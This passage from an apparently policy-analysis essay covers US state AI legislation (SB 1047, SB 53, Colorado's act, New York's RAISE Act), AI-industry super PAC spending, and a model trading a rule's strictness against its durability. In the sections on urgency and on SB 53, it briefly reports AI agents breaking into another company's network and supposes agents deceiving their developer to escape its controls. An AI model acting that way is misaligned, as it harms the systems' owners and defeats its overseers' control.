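Meta had a particular reason to object, because it published the weights of its models for anyone to use. Its deputy chief privacy officer told legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups" and "rely on standards that do not exist," according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The shutdown duty in the final text covered only copies the developer controlled, although some critics feared that developers would have to shut down copies on strangers' computers. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that a modified copy wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and a company that publishes its weights can't control what others do with them.

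Start-ups and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, also fought the bill, although hardly any start-up was going to spend $100 million training a model. Many start-ups built their products on open models and worried that Meta would stop publishing its models. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, warned that the bill would hurt innovation, while Elon Musk supported it (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024).

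Wiener argued that the bill mostly required large developers to do what they had already promised. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. None of them would have earned anything from the bill. The auditors who would have earned fees from it were barely an industry yet.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by about three to one on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

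In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He wrote that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that the state had to make developers build such systems safely. He argued that nobody can enforce rules about how people use a dangerous model once they have it.

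Taken literally, Newsom's first objection was an argument for a law covering more companies, which the industry would have liked even less. He began the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was clearly considering the economic argument. We can't tell how much the lobbying influenced him. He rejected two of the opponents' arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave the matter to Washington. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator.

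### Opposing a bill and opposing a law

SB 1047 never became law, so strictly speaking it produced no policy feedback. Its opponents were reacting to the effects they expected it to have. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash*, by contrast, examines the backlash that policies themselves generate after enactment.

When companies object to what they expect a bill to do, a legislator can respond by changing the text, as Wiener did with Anthropic. Companies that have paid to comply with a law for a year know what it costs, and new wording won't persuade them otherwise. But they may also find that it costs less than they feared, or come to value that their rivals have to comply too. A defeated bill leaves behind opponents who have raised money and learned to work together, but no compliance staff or audit firms to oppose them. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, auditors would have had their first frontier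 AI clients in 2026, two years earlier than under the Illinois law.

Colorado's 2024 AI act falls between a bill and a law in force, since the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. It was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that made important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. Legislators had already postponed its start from February to June 2026. Most of what is known about the pressure for replacement comes from a law firm's account on Mondaq, which describes four sources:

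- Technology companies, trade associations and other business groups said that the cost was out of proportion, the definitions were too vague and investment would go elsewhere.
- Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act in May 2024, raised doubts about it soon afterwards.
- Some workers feared that the rules would slow growth in the state.
- The White House criticized state AI laws in its December 2025 order and again in a policy framework in March 2026. The law firm thinks the order may have mattered most.

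Consumer and labor groups defended the act, as did its Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez. But even Rodriguez proposed a narrower replacement in August 2025, and legislators agreed to the delay only after talks with the technology companies broke down. Because the new start date came after the regular 2026 session, opponents had a second chance to change the act before it took effect.

The act had not begun to benefit job applicants by then, since none had received a notice or appealed a computer's decision under it. Some lawyers and consultants had earned fees by preparing companies for the act, but they would also earn fees by explaining its replacement.

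The case best fits Jacobs and Weaver's third mechanism, since opponents won by supporting a different law. It fits the first less well, because the governor and the industry complained so early that the losses can't have been much of a surprise.

The replacement still requires companies, from January 2027, to tell people when an automated system will help decide something important about them, explain a decision that goes against them, and offer a human review on request. A rejected applicant can see the value of an explanation, whereas hardly anyone would miss the impact assessments that the state dropped. But notices also cost companies less, so keeping these duties doesn't prove that legislators were thinking about who would defend the law later.

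### The political committees

The companies and investors that had fought SB 1047 soon had permanent organizations to fight similar bills. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator backed a new trade group, the American Innovators Network, which lobbied against state AI bills in 2025. Meta set up its own political committees that summer and fall.

The largest new organization was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the network launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favored regulation and help those who didn't.

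The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that one arm of the network supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit runs advertisements about AI policy without having to name its donors.

A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to counter it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, Sledge reports. The company has therefore funded advocacy for stricter rules that would bind both it and its competitors.

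The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores lost in June 2026.

That victory cost Leading the Future some support. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Both networks then mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. NDTV Profit gives these totals:

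| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

(The two Bores figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total.)

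Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. In its biggest general election contest, it and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The senator lost, as did most of the Republicans that AI super PACs supported, including some of Public First's (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

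Winning candidates didn't always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he ended up supporting the kind of state AI regulation the group's donors opposed.

Public First helped elect two sponsors of state AI safeguards to Congress. Scott Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was giving up, after Public First's network sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's act, won a seat in that state. California's governor had vetoed Wiener's bill and Colorado had repealed Rutinel's act, but the fights over those measures were part of the reason both men won.

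### What voters were angry about

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in the same poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher.

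Jacobs and Weaver's point about losses helps explain opposition to the AI industry's data centers. Neighbors can see and hear these large buildings, and blame them for higher electricity bills. Voters approved limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

Anger about data centers won't necessarily turn into support for frontier safeguards. In that article's August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed having a data center in their community. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, and 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party and ideology. But that doesn't show that data centers changed anyone's vote, since people who had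 already turned against Trump may have turned against a policy he promoted.

The result still changes what members of Congress have to fear. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, said they would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's spokesman replied that no AI law could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He has a point, since blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one.

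### How much of this came from SB 1047

The bill gave both sides practice. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's leaders fought it and then funded Leading the Future, which launched 11 months after the veto and made the legislator who wrote New York's frontier bill its main target. They also learned from the bill that a single state legislature could come close to regulating the whole industry.

However, much of the opposition is older than the bill. Andreessen and Horowitz had already campaigned against Biden's order in November 2023 and would have had reasons to spend on elections even without SB 1047. The launch came only weeks after the Senate refused to block state AI laws, and that defeat may have done more than SB 1047 to convince the industry that it needed allies in Congress.

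The crypto industry offers a rough test of whether an industry needs a bill like SB 1047 to organize. It never faced one, though federal regulators sued crypto companies, and it built a bigger political committee earlier than the AI industry did. That committee, Fairshake, spent $166 million on the 2026 midterms, more than both AI networks combined. Apparently, a rich industry that expects regulation will organize without one famous bill to provoke it.

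SB 1047 therefore probably affected the timing and targets of the AI committees more than whether they formed. Public First's origin is easier to trace, because it was founded to oppose Leading the Future.

This limits what a designer can gain by being cautious. A milder bill in 2024 might have delayed the industry's committees but probably wouldn't have prevented them. It could still have left them with fewer allies. Start-ups far below the bill's threshold joined the fight against SB 1047, and a bill that reassured them might have meant the largest companies fought alone.

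### Warning signs before a bill is introduced

A designer can look for trouble while the text is still easy to change:

1. How long will companies pay before anyone benefits? Write down the date when companies must start preparing and the date when someone outside government first receives something useful. Colorado companies had two years to prepare for an act that never helped anyone.
2. Do companies agree about the cost? Ask five of them to price the draft. If the answers run from $1 million to $50 million, some are badly wrong, and those that guessed low may turn against the law later. Silence from a covered company is also a bad sign, since it may not have read the draft.
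3. How many of the opponents would the bill cover? If most fall below the threshold, find out whether they would be affected indirectly, as users of open models might have been by SB 1047, or whether they fear a stricter bill later. An amendment can help with the first problem but not much with the second.
4. Does the bill unite rivals? Check after each round of amendments whether any large developer has changed sides. If none has, they can share the cost of the campaign and tell legislators that the whole industry agrees.
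5. What can opponents use immediately? Lobbying registers and campaign filings show which groups already have staff and money, though not everything. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes.
6. When will opponents get another chance? Mark every legislative session and election between the signing and the first benefit. Add any delay the governor is likely to request.
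7. What would a replacement leave out? Draft the narrower law that opponents might offer, keeping whatever the public would miss. If the draft omits the testing or the audits, find a group that would fight for them before introducing the bill.

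## Choosing between strictness and durability

A legislator who finds several of these warning signs in a bill can make it milder. A milder rule may be more likely to pass and to last, but it prevents less harm while it is in force. How much strictness to give up depends on how much more durable the change makes the rule and how soon the danger will come.

### A simple model

A rough way to compare two versions of a rule is to multiply three numbers:

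**Value = chance of enactment (p) × protection per year (S) × expected years in force**

If a rule faces a constant repeal rate of h per year, it lasts 1/h years on average. Someone who cares only about the next T years would instead use (1 − e^(−hT))/h, the average time the rule stays in force during that period. The numbers below are invented.

| | Strict rule | Modest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of enactment (p) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
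| Protection per year (S) | 10 | 4 |
| Yearly repeal rate (h) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected years in force | 2.5 | 10 |
| Value with no time limit | 15 | 32 |
| Expected years within the next three | 1.75 | 2.59 |
| Value over the next three years | 10.5 | 8.3 |

The modest rule is worth more than twice as much as the strict rule if every future year counts. The strict rule is worth more over the next three years alone, and the two are equal over about 5.3 years.

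The long-run result depends heavily on the strict rule's repeal rate. If that rate were 0.18 instead of 0.4, the strict rule would do better even with no time limit. New federal programs have ended or changed form at a rate of only 4 to 5 percent a year, so both invented rates may be too high. It is unclear how much strictness itself adds to the risk of repeal.

In the model, the choice is also final, but a legislator can propose the strict rule first and, if it fails, propose the modest one a year later. Over three years that plan is worth about 12.8, more than either rule alone. California did roughly this when it followed the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53. However, a fight over a strict bill can help opponents organize, which lowers the modest bill's chances.

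### When the danger comes

If AI could cause a catastrophe within two or three years, a rule's protection in its tenth year matters little. Such short forecasts weaken the case for patience, but they don't always favor the strict rule. In the example, the strict rule starts with an expected protection of 6 a year (0.6 × 10), against 3.2 for the modest rule. But the strict rule is more likely to disappear, and after about two years the modest rule provides more expected protection. By the end of the third year, the figures are 1.8 for the strict rule and 2.4 for the modest one. The strict rule is therefore the better choice if the danger is already here, but not if it begins in three years.

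The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, written by nearly 100 experts, on the same dilemma. Early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared if AI suddenly became more capable.

Those who want to act quickly point to the speed of the technology. Anthropic told the committee that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, criticized a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Both were defending fairly modest state laws, so urgency can also be a reason to accept legislation that can pass now.

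Others see the same speed as a reason to start gently. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said on Fiefia's panel that legislators should first define what an AI audit would measure. Governor Newsom took a middle position in his veto of SB 1047. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about where AI's capabilities were heading.

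The case for waiting is stronger for technical requirements than for reporting duties, because technical requirements may turn out to be wrong, while reporting helps supply the missing evidence. The case for waiting is also weaker now than it was in 2024, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July 2026.

### What California gave up

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text that Newsom signed in September 2025. The table compares it with the SB 1047 text that the California Legislature passed a year earlier.

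| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model, make a full shutdown possible and write a safety protocol | No duties |
| Safety document | A protocol precise enough for an outsider to check | A published framework, whose standards the developer chooses |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release, and no internal use except for training and testing | No ban, but large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
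| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Theft of model weights | A reportable incident if it raises the risk of catastrophe | A reportable incident if it leads to death or injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks |
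| Cloud companies | Identify customers who could train a covered model | No duties |
| Largest penalty | 30 percent of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation |

The change to incident reports matters because, under SB 53, a developer might not have to report that a foreign government had stolen its model weights until someone was hurt. A break-in like the one in July 2026 would also be hard to fit into the law's definition of an incident, unless the agents had deceived their own developer to escape its controls.

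Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 puts into law what the major companies already claimed to do. The law is therefore not very strict, though a company that ignores its own published framework now risks a fine.

SB 53 was stricter when it first came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee lists the changes that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, made "to address opposition concerns." He dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers keep their risk assessments of internal models out of public view.

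The milder approach won over Newsom and Anthropic. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047 but supported SB 53, praising it for avoiding "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." But among the industry's trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another technology group still wanted changes, though some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). OpenAI also had concerns about the law, and President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws threatens it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

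It is hard to know which concessions Wiener had to make. Newsom's expert group had stressed independent evaluation, so Newsom might have signed a bill that required audits starting in 2030. Dropping the audits also left the law with fewer potential defenders, because SB 53 gives auditors no income to protect.

### What New York gave up

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Hochul objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it, Davis Polk explains, and signed the amendments in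 March 2026.

The table draws on the California committee's summary of the original bill and Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026).

| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
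| Oversight | Mainly the attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, alongside the attorney general |
| Registration | Not among the main duties | Large developers file a statement every two years and pay the office's costs |

As in California, the concessions won the governor's signature without ending the opposition. Leading the Future still campaigned against the bill's author, Alex Bores.

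New York's legislature gave up a release ban, but it got more in return than California did because it gained an institution that may last. The Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, including new reporting requirements, so it can tighten part of the law without another vote. The law also funds the new office, which gives the office a reason to defend it. A hostile governor could still appoint someone who would write weak rules.

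### Tightening a modest rule later

The usual defense of a modest law is that legislators can strengthen it later. Legislators anticipated this in SB 53, writing in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day need additional legislation.

Climate researchers call this policy sequencing. In 2015 the political scientist Jonas Meckling and three colleagues found that most places with a price on carbon emissions had first supported renewable energy. The early support created companies that gained from stricter climate policy, and it made clean power cheaper. In 2010 oil companies paid for a ballot measure to suspend California's climate law. Clean-energy investors helped fund the campaign against the measure, and voters rejected it.

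A weak rule can become strict, but this can take many years. The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005 with so many free permits that their price fell almost to zero in 2007. The EU later reduced the supply, and the price passed €50 a ton in 2021.

Legislators working on AI may not have sixteen years. If legislators in the model were certain to double the modest rule's protection from 4 to 8 after two years, that rule would be worth about 10.8 over three years, slightly more than the strict one. With only an even chance of the increase, it would be worth 9.5, less than the strict rule.

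The climate policies also began by paying somebody, whereas SB 53 began by imposing a duty and created no industry that wants a stricter version. AI policy could follow the climate sequence more closely by first funding outside testers, who would then have a reason to support mandatory testing.

Illinois may be an example of faster tightening. Nine months after California adopted SB 53, which did not require audits, Illinois made audits mandatory for frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on published frameworks. Once companies had written frameworks for California, requiring audits of them in Illinois was a smaller step than it would have been in 2024.

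However, this was a different legislature acting during a year of serious AI incidents, and it might have required audits without California's example. California has not restored its audit requirement, though Wiener said in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor. Fiefia said Utah is also considering whether to require them.

### When a partial solution satisfies people

Andrea Campbell, the political scientist who studied Social Security, has described how a partial solution can reduce support for a better one. In 1965 Congress created Medicare and Medicaid for the people private insurers served worst, whose hardship had been among the best arguments for covering everyone. Covering many of them weakened the campaign for universal insurance. Congress didn't pass the Affordable Care Act until 45 years later, and that law still left millions uninsured.

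That history doesn't prove that the partial solution caused the delay. President Truman's plan for national health insurance had already failed in the 1940s, before either program existed. Medicaid also helped in 2010, when Congress expanded it instead of creating a new program.

Illinois provides some evidence that SB 53 did not reduce demand for stricter AI laws. The risk is probably greater when a modest law satisfies the best-organized part of a coalition. If Congress protected children from chatbots and did nothing about frontier models, many of the parents who fought the 2025 moratorium could reasonably stop campaigning. A modest frontier law is less likely to weaken demand if it produces information that alarms people. SB 53's annual incident reports, which begin in 2027, could provide such information, but they leave out company names and may reveal little.

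### Laws that lose their effect

A modest law can also weaken without any vote. Policy drift occurs when a policy's text stays fixed while changing circumstances reduce its effect. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour after 2009, and by 2025 inflation had cut its value by about a third.

The main state laws on frontier models cover only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to build an equally capable model. If the amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when a law passed would need about 4 × 10^24 three years later, or 4 percent of the threshold. The law would not cover a model trained with so few operations, even if it were as dangerous as the ones legislators had worried about.

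SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning toward its threshold, which prevents one way of avoiding it, but doesn't count the computing a finished model uses to work through a problem. Its revenue test leaves another gap, since a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would escape the main duties. SB 1047 would have covered such a company because its test used the cost of training instead of revenue.

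Drift acts like an extra risk of repeal. If both rules in the model also lost their effect at a rate of 0.2 a year, the long-run value of the modest rule would fall from 32 to 10.7, and that of the strict rule from 15 to 10. Most of the modest rule's advantage would disappear, because staying in force longer adds less value if the rule stops working.

Legislators can respond to drift in at least three ways:

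| Remedy | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an agency update the definitions | SB 1047 told a state agency to revise its computing thresholds every year, with a board's approval | Quick, and needs no new law | A hostile governor's appointees could loosen them |
| Schedule reviews | SB 53 has the Department of Technology recommend changes every year from 2027 | Hard to use against the law | Legislators can ignore the advice |
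| Set an expiry date | Congress gave its 1994 ban on assault weapons ten years | Forces legislators to reconsider | Opponents only have to prevent renewal |

The assault weapons ban expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Expiry dates suit laws whose defenders can win a vote every few years, such as the one that limits nuclear operators' liability. They are a poor choice for AI safeguards that hardly anyone is organized to defend.

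Letting an agency update thresholds is the best way to keep them current, if the law limits how far the agency can loosen them. The law could let the agency lower the computing threshold but require a new statute to raise it. It could also lower the threshold automatically unless the agency acted, so that delay would no longer help opponents. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the original threshold would have stayed in place until the agency adopted a new one. A separate minimum training cost, like the one in that bill, would keep small companies exempt.

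The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and lets regulators consider other signs of risk, such as test results and the number of users. That helps with dangerous models that need little computing power, but developers may find it harder to know in advance whether the law covers them.

### When not to give up strictness

A concession isn't worth making if the opponents who asked for it will keep opposing the bill. Before making one, a legislator can ask each group to say in writing what change would end its opposition. If a group won't name a change, weakening the bill to satisfy it will probably gain nothing.

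Some concessions make a law both weaker and less durable. Removing audits reduces protection and eliminates the auditors who might defend the law. Keeping incident reports from the insurers and cyber-defense firms that could use them also reduces protection and loses potential defenders. If a bill has to become milder, cutting the penalties or raising the revenue threshold is usually better than cutting the provisions that give other groups a stake in the law.

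A legislator also shouldn't trade away the one duty that makes a law more than a formality. If SB 53 had required developers to publish frameworks but not to follow them, it would have added almost nothing to what they were already doing. In the model, S would be close to zero, and the law couldn't make up for that by lasting longer.

A modest federal law that overrides state laws deserves particular suspicion when the state laws may be stricter, because its benefit is only the protection it adds beyond theirs. If a federal rule provides 4 units of protection a year and replaces state rules that provide 3, the gain is 1 unit a year. If it replaces state rules that provide 5, the country loses 1 unit every year the federal rule lasts, so a more durable rule causes a larger total loss.

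Finally, strictness matters most where the harm would be irreversible and current models could already cause it. Legislators can fix a weak rule on chatbot disclosures after the first complaints, but fixing a weak rule on biological weapons after an attack would not undo the harm. If tests show that a model could help someone carry out such an attack, a ban on releasing it is worth keeping even if the next government is likely to repeal it.
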